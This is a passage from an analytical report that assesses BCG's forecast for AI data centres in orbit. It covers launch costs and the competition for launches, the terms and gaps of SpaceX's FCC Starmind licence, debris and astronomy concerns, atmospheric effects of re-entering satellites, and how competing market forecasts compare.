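Prices did fall, though. Van Berkel shows that Falcon cut the cost of reaching orbit to about a tenth of what it would have been on the earlier trend. This record suggests that SpaceX tends to deliver late and that customers get less of the saving than Musk implies.

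BCG's central case is more cautious than Musk's predictions. Going from $1,500 to $500 in five to ten years means a fall of 10% to 20% a year. Reaching $100 by 2040 would require a fall of about 18% a year from now.

A delay would be expensive but might not be fatal. Launching 28,000 one-tonne satellites a year would cost $14 billion at $500 per kilogram and $42 billion at $1,500, compared with revenue of about $280 billion. If the satellites still weighed two tonnes at the higher price, launch would cost $84 billion, or 30% of revenue. A fall in either launch prices or satellite weight could therefore partly make up for the lack of the other, but the forecast is doubtful if neither falls.

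### Competition for launches

Taylor (2026), in the Analysys Mason note *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer*, says that launch supply is already tight and that orbital data centres will wait behind satellite networks that earn money sooner. Taylor therefore treats many of the announced fleets as long-term positioning.

Starlink is the largest competitor for Starship launches. SpaceX has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit and plans another 12,000. If each lasts five years, maintaining 22,000 would take 4,400 replacements a year, or about 170 Starship flights carrying 26 each. A SpaceX commentator, quoted by Boyle, said the September flight added as much bandwidth as 20 Falcon 9 launches, so SpaceX gives up a lot of internet capacity whenever it fills a Starship with something else. The company may already be moving Starlink off Falcon 9. Wall (2026), in *A vision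 of the future*, reports that November was the first month in four years in which no Falcon 9 carried Starlink satellites.

NASA also needs Starship. It plans to test a Starship lander in Earth orbit in 2027 and land astronauts on the Moon in early 2028, but its inspector general has warned that SpaceX may not have the vehicle ready in time. Each landing needs extra launches to refuel the lander in orbit, and estimates range from six to 22.

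These missions could easily absorb every Starship flight in 2027 and 2028. They would matter less by the late 2030s, when Starlink and two Moon landings a year would need at most about 210 flights annually, on top of the 280 to 560 for a 14 GW computing fleet. That is a substantial addition, but if Starship can fly 560 times a year for computing alone, it can probably manage the combined total of 770.

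Competition is more likely to determine who owns the fleet than whether it gets built. SpaceX can launch its own computing satellites first, while Starcloud and other customers have to wait and pay its markup.

Delays in the next few years would also do less damage to the forecast than they seem to, because most satellites launched before 2035 will have worn out by 2040. But the industry would lose practice, and a computing fleet that starts in 2034 would have to go through redesigns like Starlink's while already launching tens of thousands of satellites a year.

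## What has been built and permitted so far

A few small, experimental computing satellites have reached orbit, but no company has yet flown one anywhere near 100 kW. Nearly everything else that people call an orbital data centre is a contract, a permit or a plan.

### Projects as of December 2026

The table starts with hardware that has flown. Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) is the source for some of the smaller projects.

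| Stage | Project | Power | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In orbit | Starcloud-1 | About 1 kW | November 2025 | Ran an Nvidia H100; still in orbit in spring 2026 |
| In orbit | Three-Body constellation, China | Unclear | May 2025 | First 12 of about 2,800 planned satellites |
| In orbit | Planet's Pelican imaging satellites | Unclear | Flying by June 2026 | Carry Nvidia GPUs |
| In orbit | Edge Aerospace's test computer | Unclear | March 2026 | Processed data aboard a shared satellite mission |
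| Contract | Google's Project Suncatcher, with Planet | Unclear | Early 2027 | Google is paying for the first tests |
| Licence | SpaceX's Starmind | 160 to 210 kW average per satellite | Late 2027 | Up to one million satellites allowed, none launched |
| Application | Starcloud's large constellation | Up to 200 kW per satellite | Unclear | 88,000 satellites, awaiting US approval |
| Application | Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | Unclear | Unclear | 51,600 satellites, awaiting US approval |
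| Announcement | China's "Space Cloud" | Unclear | 2030 | A target reported by state media |

The AI hardware in orbit probably draws less than 100 kW in total. BCG's forecast implies 14 GW at the end of 2040. Growing to that from 100 kW at the end of 2026 would take 17 doublings in 14 years, or one about every ten months.

Much of this hardware also serves the smallest of BCG's three groups of customers. Planet's GPUs process images from the satellites that carry them, and the Three-Body satellites handle data collected in space. These projects show that computing in orbit is useful to satellite operators, which nobody seriously disputes, but they provide little evidence about whether a translation company would use it.

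**Starcloud** planned to follow Starcloud-1 with a larger satellite in late 2026, and then a 200 kW design that it intends to launch on Starship. If all 88,000 satellites in its application had that capacity, they would provide 17.6 GW, near the top of the 11 to 19 GW that BCG's revenue forecast implies. The chips alone would cost about $530 billion at $30 million per megawatt. Starcloud raised $170 million in this year's funding round, so the 88,000 figure is best read as a request for permission to expand.

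SpaceX plans to launch the first Starmind satellite in late 2027. It had earlier spoken of flying prototypes in early 2027, so either the schedule has slipped or a test version will come first. The satellites will use Kyber Galaxy, the version of Vera Rubin that Nvidia presented on 1 December 2026. Kyber Galaxy has not yet run in orbit. Wall (2026) writes in *The heart of Starmind* that it could also go into other AI spacecraft. That would help smaller companies, which can't easily pay for a custom computer.

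**Google** still expects its first test in early 2027, on the Owl satellites that Planet is developing. James Mason, Planet's chief space officer, told Via Satellite that this phase is about reducing risk for Google. Google's contract also pays for higher-power satellites that Planet wants for its imaging business, so Planet gains even if orbital data centres never find a market. Google has mentioned two prototypes, which can test its chips and a laser link but not its proposed formation of 81 satellites.

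**Blue Origin**, the rocket company owned by Jeff Bezos, applied in March 2026 for approval of its 51,600 satellites. Like SpaceX, it builds its own large rocket, New Glenn, so it could launch them without paying a competitor's markup.

**China** matters to the forecast because BCG's forecast covers the global market, and Chinese satellites need no American licence. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, leads the Three-Body project. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that state media announced plans for AI data centres in space over the next five years, including an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. The Three-Body project's 12 small satellites are currently a better guide to China's progress than the 2030 target.

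### What the Starmind licence allows

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to operate up to one million Starmind satellites. The FCC controls commercial use of radio frequencies in the United States, so American operators need its permission to communicate with their satellites. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centres. Five of the nine are American, and the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

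The licence covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. SpaceX originally proposed 500 to 2,000 km, according to Particle.news' *FCC Opens Public Comment on SpaceX Plan for Orbital AI Data Centers*.

Starmind would normally send its data by laser through Starlink. The FCC's permission covers a backup radio link, which would let SpaceX track a satellite, check its condition and send it commands if the lasers failed. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that SpaceX must not interfere with other authorised users of the link's frequencies and must accept any interference from them.

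SpaceX must also report to the FCC twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered, and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. Those reports will be a much better way to follow the project than its announcements.

### What it leaves out

The most important limit on SpaceX's permission is altitude. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for the two bands below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan and get its licence modified before using them. Canales (2026) says in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* that SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km. If so, SpaceX can't yet deploy most of the million satellites.

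SpaceX also wants the option of moving some dead satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC, which normally requires satellites in this region to re-enter within five years of finishing their missions, deferred the request. This deferral is part of why EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) describes the application as partly granted and partly deferred.

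The FCC did not carry out an environmental review, and it said it was not its role to judge whether orbital data centres are commercially viable. Its approval is therefore not evidence that Starmind makes economic sense.

The licence also does not cover launches, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. Canales calculates that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. Maintaining a 14 GW fleet would take 280 to 560 fully loaded launches a year, so even BCG's forecast would require two to four times the number now allowed. SpaceX has more than a decade to get further approvals, but each increase means more noise, airspace closures and opportunities for local opposition.

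### Deadlines far beyond BCG's forecast

The FCC sets deadlines so that companies don't reserve frequencies and then leave them unused. A satellite counts toward a deadline only once it is operating in its assigned orbit. The table compares each deadline with the 14 GW that BCG forecasts for 2040, assuming 100 kW of computing per satellite.

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites required | Computing | Relative to 14 GW |
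|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 100 kW | Almost nothing |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 10 GW | 0.7 times |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 50 GW | 3.6 times |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 100 GW | 7.1 times |

If SpaceX built steadily between the second and third deadlines, it would pass 14 GW in early 2036, nearly five years before BCG's date. At the average of 160 to 210 kW per satellite that Musk now promises, the full constellation would provide 160 to 210 GW, about as much as BCG's entire implied AI market in 2040, on the ground and in orbit.

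The launch rate makes this very unlikely. With satellites that last five years, SpaceX would need to launch an average of 200,000 a year to have a million working in November 2040. Following the FCC's timetable exactly would push that to 300,000 a year after 2038:

1. SpaceX would have to add 500,000 satellites between November 2038 and November 2040.
2. It would also have to replace the 100,000 it launched before November 2035.
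3. That makes 600,000 launches of satellites in two years, or 300,000 a year.
4. With full loads of 100 tonnes, Starship would fly 3,000 times a year if each satellite weighed one tonne, or 6,000 times if each weighed two.

SpaceX seems to accept the scale of this. In its stock market filing, quoted by Canales, the company wrote that its goal of adding 100 GW a year "will require thousands of launches per year".

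SpaceX could meet the first deadline, by contrast, by launching one satellite in 2033, and it would still hold a licence for a million. Starlink's terms are much stricter. When the FCC approved another 7,500 second-generation Starlinks in January 2026, it gave SpaceX until December 2028 to deploy half of the authorised satellites and until December 2031 to deploy the rest, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). SpaceX therefore has just under three years to deploy half of the authorised Starlinks, compared with 12 years to deploy half of Starmind.

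Holding the Starmind licence also costs SpaceX very little. Satellite operators have traditionally posted a bond, which they lose if they miss their deadlines. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive both the bond and the deadlines for Starmind. In July 2026, before deciding on the application, the FCC overhauled its licensing rules. The new rules require no bond from systems outside a processing round, in which the FCC considers competing applications together. The FCC therefore set deadlines for Starmind but did not require a bond.

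The deadlines may not hold either. In June 2026, the FCC waived Amazon's 30 July deadline to deploy half of its 3,232 internet satellites but imposed a 20-month penalty affecting the company's radio spectrum, according to Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026). A similar penalty would hardly hurt Starmind, which uses radio only as a backup and already has to accept interference.

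Newsweek reports that the authorisation doesn't specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites, while GeekRadar and Smith both give 2040 as the deadline for the full constellation. These accounts are compatible if the deadline is only a condition for keeping the full licence. Operators that missed an FCC deadline have usually kept the satellites they had and lost the right to add more.

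The licence is weak evidence that BCG's forecast will come true. It removes one obstacle, at least below 600 km, but commits SpaceX to only one satellite in the next seven years. Canales, who used to work at Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed the application, goes further and concludes that the record supports a pilot fleet at most. That fairly describes what SpaceX has to do to keep its licence for now, but it is less convincing as a limit on what the company will build, because SpaceX can miss its own target by 86% and still match BCG's midpoint.

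### Who objected, and the replies

Kuiper Systems (Amazon's satellite internet business), Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) formally asked the FCC to deny the application. The FCC denied all three petitions. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX, so they had a commercial reason to oppose the application as well as a technical interest in avoiding SpaceX's satellites.

SpaceX and its opponents also disagreed over whether the company should be allowed to skip the usual competitive process. SpaceX described Starmind as the first system of its kind, and opponents replied that Starcloud had already run AI models on a satellite. Their objection had some merit as far as the technology was concerned, but one 60 kg satellite is a weak precedent for a million large ones.

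In comments quoted by Smith, the Secure World Foundation called the applications for orbital data centres "a qualitative shift in the scale" of satellite constellations. It asked the FCC for a thorough technical review rather than outright rejection. It wanted the review to cover launch pollution, the atmospheric effects of re-entry and the cumulative impact on astronomy, as well as radio interference.

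In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) called environmental and sustainability concerns "baseless fearmongering". The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), a campaign group, quoted the phrase in a reply a week later. The group has since commented on applications from Blue Origin, Starcloud and two smaller companies, Cowboy Space and Orbital Compute, so the same arguments will probably come up again with each decision.

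The FCC took a narrower position than SpaceX, saying that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. It didn't find the concerns baseless. The AAS answers that no other licensing agency can take optical and infrared astronomy into account, so nobody will if the FCC doesn't. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, also accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact, according to a Washington Post report cited in Grossman's *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (2026).

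The FCC's answer leaves the main environmental questions open, even if the agency is right about its legal powers. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that decisions with global consequences should not rest on domestic licensing alone. He also pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty requires the United States to have "due regard" for other countries' interests. A court, Congress or an international agreement could later impose limits that the FCC did not, which is a risk to BCG's forecast.

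### Crowding in dawn-dusk orbits

Dawn-dusk orbits get crowded because there is, in effect, only one narrow ring at each altitude. An orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun all year only if it has the right tilt for its altitude, which at 600 km is about 98° to the equator. A dawn-dusk orbit must also cross the equator at around 6 am and 6 pm local time.

The ring at 600 km is about 43,800 km long. If all 140,000 satellites in a 14 GW fleet shared it, they would be 313 m apart. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 m. A million of them could not fit in one ring because each would have only 44 m.

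Operators would therefore use many rings at different altitudes. With 100 rings, each 1 km above the last, the 140,000 satellites would be 31 km apart within each ring. That spacing is manageable, but a single fleet would fill 100 km of altitude.

Satellites travelling the same way round a ring move slowly relative to each other, so they have time to avoid a collision, but those travelling the other way are far more dangerous. Smith notes that the orbit has two versions, dawn-dusk and dusk-dawn. One crosses the equator northwards in the morning and the other in the evening. They follow almost the same path in opposite directions, so two satellites at the same altitude could meet over the equator at about 15 km per second. Each would pass through the crossing points about 30 times a day.

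Even satellites going the same way can cross paths if their orbits cross the equator at different local times. With a half-hour difference, they meet near the poles at about 1 km per second. Operators can avoid both problems by coordinating directions and altitudes, which is straightforward for one company but harder for nine companies in several countries.

Other satellites already use this region. Radar satellites favour dawn-dusk orbits because they need a lot of power. Boucher (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian satellites. Replacing a fifth of a 14 GW fleet every year would send an average of 77 satellites up and 77 down each day, often through altitudes that other operators use.

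### Dead satellites and debris

A satellite that fails without warning can't steer out of the way. The table estimates how many satellites could lose their steering each year in a 14 GW fleet and in the full Starmind constellation, assuming every failure has this effect.

| Share that fail | 14 GW fleet (28,000 launched a year) | One million satellites (200,000 launched a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1%, like recent Starlinks after three years | About 310 | 2,200 |
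| 10%, in BCG's central case | 2,800 | 20,000 |
| 30%, BCG's starting point | 8,400 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits for each failure rate, because a satellite whose chips have failed may still be able to steer. But they support Radisic's warning that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead objects in orbit.

Objects stay in orbit longer at higher altitudes, which is why the FCC treats 600 km as a dividing line. Below it, the thin air usually brings debris down within several years. At 800 km the fall can take centuries, and above 1,000 km it can take a thousand years or more. Intact computing satellites would fall faster than most objects because their large panels catch more air, but small, dense collision fragments would not.

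Large panels are also easier for debris to hit. A 14 GW fleet would have 56 to 79 km² of solar panel, compared with about 1 km² on all of today's Starlink satellites. The risk grows less than the area does, because panels in a dawn-dusk orbit fly edge-on and most fast debris comes from ahead. A small hole in a panel also reduces its power only slightly, though one in a liquid radiator could disable the satellite.

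Debris from one collision can cause others, a chain reaction known as the Kessler syndrome. Van Berkel warns of such a cascade among satellites flying a few hundred metres apart to share a training job. The main workload in BCG's forecast, latency-tolerant inference, avoids this most dangerous arrangement because it doesn't require satellites to fly that close together.

### Light, heat and radio noise

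The AAS says it is "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's decision. It argues that Starmind will undermine decades of federal investment in observatories, and that large satellites in high orbits could stay bright later into the night.

An astronomer on the equator sees a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit only near the ends of the night. It can stay above the horizon for up to about 1.6 hours after sunset at 600 km, and up to 2 hours at 1,002 km. The sky takes about 1.2 hours to become fully dark, so the higher satellites would intrude on roughly twice as much fully dark time each evening and morning. The satellites would be visible for longer from observatories nearer the poles.

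Dawn-dusk satellites therefore leave the middle of the night clear at low latitudes, where many large telescopes are. They would still seriously interfere with searches that must look near the Sun at twilight, such as those for some near-Earth asteroids.

Heat and radio emissions are harder to avoid. Each satellite radiates 100 kW of heat, which is a major problem for infrared astronomy, according to van Berkel. Painting the satellite black reduces reflected sunlight but not this heat. Satellites' electronics also emit unintended radio noise. The LOFAR radio telescope has detected this noise from Starlinks at 115 to 175 MHz, and a computing satellite would contain many more electronics.

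### Aluminium oxide from burning satellites

Satellites are made largely of aluminium. When one burns up on re-entry, the metal turns into particles of aluminium oxide, from a few billionths to a few millionths of a metre across. According to van Berkel, in the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) simulation of 10,000 tonnes a year, particles released above the equator drifted towards the poles and accumulated 10 to 30 km up, beyond 30° north and south. That region includes part of the ozone layer.

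The simulated temperature changes weakened the springtime ozone hole, which on its own would be a benefit. But aluminium oxide can also provide surfaces for the reactions that destroy ozone, so the overall effect might be harmful. One simulation isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

It is also unclear whether the 10,000 tonnes is the mass of the satellites, as Van Berkel says, or the mass of the oxide. The difference is small. Aluminium gains 89% in weight when it turns into oxide, so a one-tonne satellite that was half aluminium and burned up completely would produce 0.94 tonnes of oxide.

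| Fleet | Re-entering each year | Relative to NOAA's 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 GW, satellites of 1 to 2 tonnes | 28,000–56,000 tonnes | 3 to 6 times |
| One million satellites of 1 to 2 tonnes | 200,000–400,000 tonnes | 20 to 40 times |
| Musk's long-term goal | 1 million to 10 million tonnes | 100 to 1,000 times |

Nobody can safely multiply the simulated effects by the same factors, because the atmosphere may not respond in proportion.

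If regulators capped re-entries at 10,000 tonnes a year, operators could replace 10,000 one-tonne satellites annually and keep 50,000 in orbit. Those would provide 5 GW, just over a third of the 14 GW that BCG forecasts. With two-tonne satellites, the limit would be 2.5 GW.

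## How other forecasts compare

Published forecasts for orbital data centres range from a few billion dollars to a trillion, and their dates range from 2028 to the 2040s or later. Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters measuring different things.

MarketsandMarkets' *Space-based Data Center Market* forecasts a $28 billion market in 2040, about a tenth of BCG's figure. Fortune Business Insights' *Space-Based Data Center Market Size and Future Outlook* forecasts $3.8 billion by 2034, while Futurum's Burke forecasts $1 trillion as early as 2030. Wang's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* reports that Morgan Stanley has modelled SpaceX's capacity rather than the market.

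| Forecaster | Figure | Year | What it measures | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | $240–320 billion | 2040 | Annual revenue from AI computing in orbit | Advises technology companies |
| MarketsandMarkets | $28 billion | 2040 | Annual market for processing, storage and communications in orbit | Sells market reports |
| Fortune Business Insights | $3.8 billion | 2034 | Similar, including satellites' own data | Sells market reports |
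| Burke | $1 trillion | 2030 | Capital spending that orbit could compete for | Advises vendors |
| Morgan Stanley | 380 GW | 2040 | SpaceX's AI computing, on the ground and in orbit | Helped lead SpaceX's stock market listing |

### Addressable and actual spending

Burke's trillion is an addressable market, the spending that orbital computing could compete for. New Space Economy's *SpaceX's $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) distinguishes the total market, the serviceable part that a company could supply, and the obtainable part that it could win. In BCG's forecast, the total is about $2.2 trillion. Latency-tolerant inference, the largest serviceable part, would be a little over $900 billion if it kept its 2030 share. Orbital computing would win $240 billion to $320 billion of the total.

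Burke's $1 trillion figure belongs at the serviceable level. It is a third of the $3 trillion that companies might spend on AI computing in 2030 in what Burke calls a "bull case". At Futurum's figures for current orbital costs, including chips, $1 trillion would buy about 95,000 satellites of 100 kW. SpaceX plans to launch its first such satellite in late 2027, so the $1 trillion makes no sense as a sales forecast for 2030.

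SpaceX's own market estimate is larger still. Taylor reports it as $28.5 trillion, including about $2.4 trillion for AI, while New Space Economy reports $26.5 trillion for AI alone. The smaller AI figure may cover only infrastructure, and neither is an estimate of what SpaceX will earn in orbit. The research firm MoffettNathanson called the total "absurd", according to The Daily Upside's *Bulls Dominate Wall Street's Analysis of SpaceX*.

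### Revenue and capacity

The MarketsandMarkets and BCG forecasts may imply similar amounts of computing, although they appear to differ by a factor of ten. MarketsandMarkets expects the number of satellites or computing nodes to rise from 56 in 2026 to 14,332 in 2040. Its revenue forecast grows by the same factor, about 256, so each would bring in roughly $2 million a year in both 2026 and 2040. BCG's forecast also works out to about $2 million for each 100 kW satellite.

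The difference in revenue therefore comes from the number of satellites. But satellites in 2040 should be far more powerful than today's, and MarketsandMarkets expects those of 1 MW or more to be the fastest-growing class. If its 14,332 satellites averaged 1 MW, they would provide 14 GW, the same as BCG's midpoint.

There is reason to be careful with MarketsandMarkets' total, because its figures are inconsistent. *Space-based Data Center Market worth $28.16 billion by 2040*, a press release from August 2026, gives annual growth of 18.3%, but going from $0.11 billion to $28.16 billion in 14 years requires 49%. At 18.3%, the market would reach only $1.2 billion. The satellite count supports the higher rate, but the fastest-growing class grows at 32.6% a year, and the whole market can't grow faster than its fastest-growing class.

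Morgan Stanley's 380 GW for SpaceX is about twice the computing that BCG's dollar figures imply for the whole world. Wang doesn't say how much of it would be in orbit, but if 4% were, SpaceX alone would match BCG's 14 GW. Wang is optimistic about SpaceX but still finds several material inconsistencies in how the bank treats orbital computing.

### Satellites' own data

Fortune Business Insights values the 2025 market at $1.28 billion, about 40 times MarketsandMarkets' figure of $0.03 billion. Both firms published after 2025 had ended, so the gap must come from a difference in what they count.

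Fortune Business Insights' forecast covers data that satellites generate themselves, receive from other satellites or receive from the ground. Only the data from the ground corresponds to the delay-tolerant work that most of BCG's forecast depends on. MarketsandMarkets also cites growth in space-generated data as a main reason for its forecast.

The space consultancy Novaspace rates Earth observation and defence as the most credible early uses of computing in orbit, and AI computing for people on the ground as one of the least mature (Filotico, Puteaux and colleagues, *Space Data Centers*, 2026). Taylor expects high prices to restrict early demand to governments, armed forces and other niches. Even Starcloud's Johnston told McKinsey that the company's near-term business would mostly be inference for other spacecraft. Market reports could therefore show rapid growth for years without providing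 evidence that the main customers in BCG's forecast will pay for computing in orbit.

### When orbit becomes practical

Forecasts of timing also use different milestones. The table uses Sriram's Reuters report for JPMorgan and the consultancy Altman Solon, Giella for Karen Howard and Matt Garman, and 董's *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍，十年内难撼传统玩家* for Barclays.

| Forecaster | Date | What happens then | Interest |
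|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2026 | 2028 | Large-scale deployment | Runs SpaceX |
| Parrack and Moorhouse | 2029–2031 | Orbit competes on cost, if Starship stays on track | Research organisation |
| JPMorgan | After 2029 | SpaceX turns to orbit for new capacity | Helped lead SpaceX's listing |
| Bain & Company | Early 2030s | Orbital data centres could begin to scale | Advises companies |
| Karen Howard, US Government Accountability Office | Mid-2030s | Orbital centres can replace large ones on the ground | Public auditor |
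| Barclays | After 2036 | Any threat to ground operators | Investment bank |
| Altman Solon | 2036 or later | Any displacement of ground centres | Advises telecoms and technology companies |
| Nishball and colleagues | About 2040 | Cost parity, in their base case | Sells research |
| Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | After 2036–2046 | Orbital centres become economic | Sells computing on the ground |

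Many of these dates are compatible. Orbital data centres could begin to scale in 2032, become large enough to replace big ground facilities in 2035 and still cost more until 2040. BCG's estimate that they will become technically feasible between 2031 and 2036 is also consistent with these dates.

Garman contradicts the optimists most directly. He thinks it "highly unlikely" that orbital data centres will be economically feasible or practical in the next decade or two, because rocket launches are infrequent and expensive.

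The most extreme dates come from Musk, who sells rockets, and Garman, who sells ground computing. Howard, who sells neither, falls between them. Banks also have a stake, because they earn fees for raising capital. Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX to need about $84 billion of outside capital a year from 2027 to 2034, or around $670 billion in total. Bank of America also helped lead the listing, so it is more telling that it calls the long-term viability of orbital data centres "unproven".

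Parrack and Moorhouse have no obvious stake but are more optimistic than BCG. They expect little orbital computing before 2030, but think orbit could credibly take much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s. In their slow scenario, about 4 GW is launched in 2031. Launching that much every year, with satellites that last five years, would keep 20 GW in orbit, more than BCG's forecast implies. But the scenario requires about 1,095 Starship launches in 2031. Starship flew four times in 2026, so its flight rate would have to triple every year for five years. They admit that they have little good evidence on which to base these timelines.

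Musk tends to predict that orbit will become the cheapest place to compute in two or three years. His October 2025 prediction meant late 2027 to late 2028. Parrack and Moorhouse, writing in May 2026, quote him as recently saying "within two years, maybe three". If he said that in 2026, the date had moved to 2028 or 2029. He also wants to launch 100 GW a year by 2029, but MoffettNathanson says there won't be enough materials. He will probably miss his earliest deadline, October 2027, because SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite around then.

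### What the betting shows

In May 2026, bettors on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, put the chance of 1 GW of orbital computing by the end of 2031 at 20%. The question excludes computing for satellites' own work, so it is a better test of BCG's forecast than most market reports.

In March, related questions on Manifold's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* page gave a 35% chance of a working 100 MW data centre in space before 2031. They gave a 5% chance that at least 1% of data centre capacity would be in orbit by the end of 2028.

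These odds predate Starship's first orbital flight and the Starmind licence, so they may now be too low. They are also hard to reconcile with each other. Bettors gave SpaceX a 26% chance of running 10,000 chips as powerful as an H100 in orbit by 2032, which would take only around 10 MW. They thought a 100 MW centre was more likely, even though SpaceX is the company best placed to build one.

Even if orbital capacity doesn't reach 1 GW in 2031, BCG's forecast could still be right. A fleet with 1 GW at the end of 2035 would reach 14 GW by the end of 2040 if it grew 70% a year.

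### How much weight a 14-year forecast deserves

Satellite companies made similar promises in the 1990s. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite phone network, began service in November 1998 and hoped for around 500,000 customers by the end of 1999. It had roughly 20,000 when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Teledesic planned a satellite internet network of 840 satellites, later cut to 288. It launched one test satellite and stopped work in 2002.

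Both ideas worked eventually. New owners bought Iridium's network for about $25 million, and it now has more than two million subscriptions, though many are for tracking devices instead of phones. Starlink has built a far larger internet network than Teledesic planned, but about two decades later. The early forecasters were wrong mainly about timing and what customers would pay.

Forecasts of new technology have also been far too low. In the early 1980s, McKinsey advised the telephone company AT&T that about 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000, as The Economist recounted in 1999. The United States alone had about 109 million by then. The same growth hurt the satellite phone company Iridium, because travellers who might have bought its phones could increasingly use ordinary mobiles. Orbital data centres face a similar risk. Forecasting their market share also requires forecasting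 how quickly ground data centres will get power, and an error in that could matter more than an error about rockets.

Richard Albright tested a longer list of predictions in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had named 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

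That gives mild support to BCG's claim about technical feasibility, but less to its 10% to 15% share, because predicting that a technology will exist is much easier than predicting its sales. Morgan Stanley forecasts that SpaceX's AI revenue will be $190 billion in 2030, just four years ahead, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $322 billion, according to Stockopedia's *Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX revenue to hit $3.4 trillion in 2040*. BCG's range for 2040 is proportionally narrower than the gap between those two forecasts, and far too narrow for a market that barely exists.

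### What would make BCG's forecast usable

BCG could give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes, including less than 1% of AI workloads running in space and more than 15%. An investor deciding whether to fund a radiator factory needs to know how likely the market is to stay tiny.

BCG links the cost premium to launch prices, satellite weight and failure rates, so it could make its forecast conditional by publishing a market share for each combination. Bain lists signs to watch, such as a sustained slowdown in data centre construction on the ground, longer waits for grid connections and faster reuse of rockets. Neither firm gives the level at which any of these would change its forecast. Sceptics are often just as vague. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, concludes from Turyshev's study that the technology is a long way off but gives no date, so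 the claim can't be checked.

Intermediate dates would let readers judge the forecast before 2040. The table works backwards from 14 GW at the end of that year.

| If capacity grows each year by | End of 2030 | End of 2032 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 MW | 550 MW | 1.8 GW |
| 100% | 14 MW | 55 MW | 440 MW |
| 200% | 0.2 MW | 2 MW | 58 MW |

Low capacity in 2030 would be almost no evidence against the forecast, since a fleet that doubled every year would need only 14 MW by then to reach 14 GW by 2040. Capacity at the end of 2035 will be a much better test. If less than about 60 MW is in orbit then, capacity would have to more than triple every year to reach 14 GW in time.

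BCG would also have to define what counts as AI computing in space. Under Manifold's 10 GW question, a facility counts only after it has run continuously for at least 30 days. BCG could adopt a similar rule, exclude computers that process only their own satellite's data, and publish the share it expects to be in orbit, measured in gigawatts as well as dollars.
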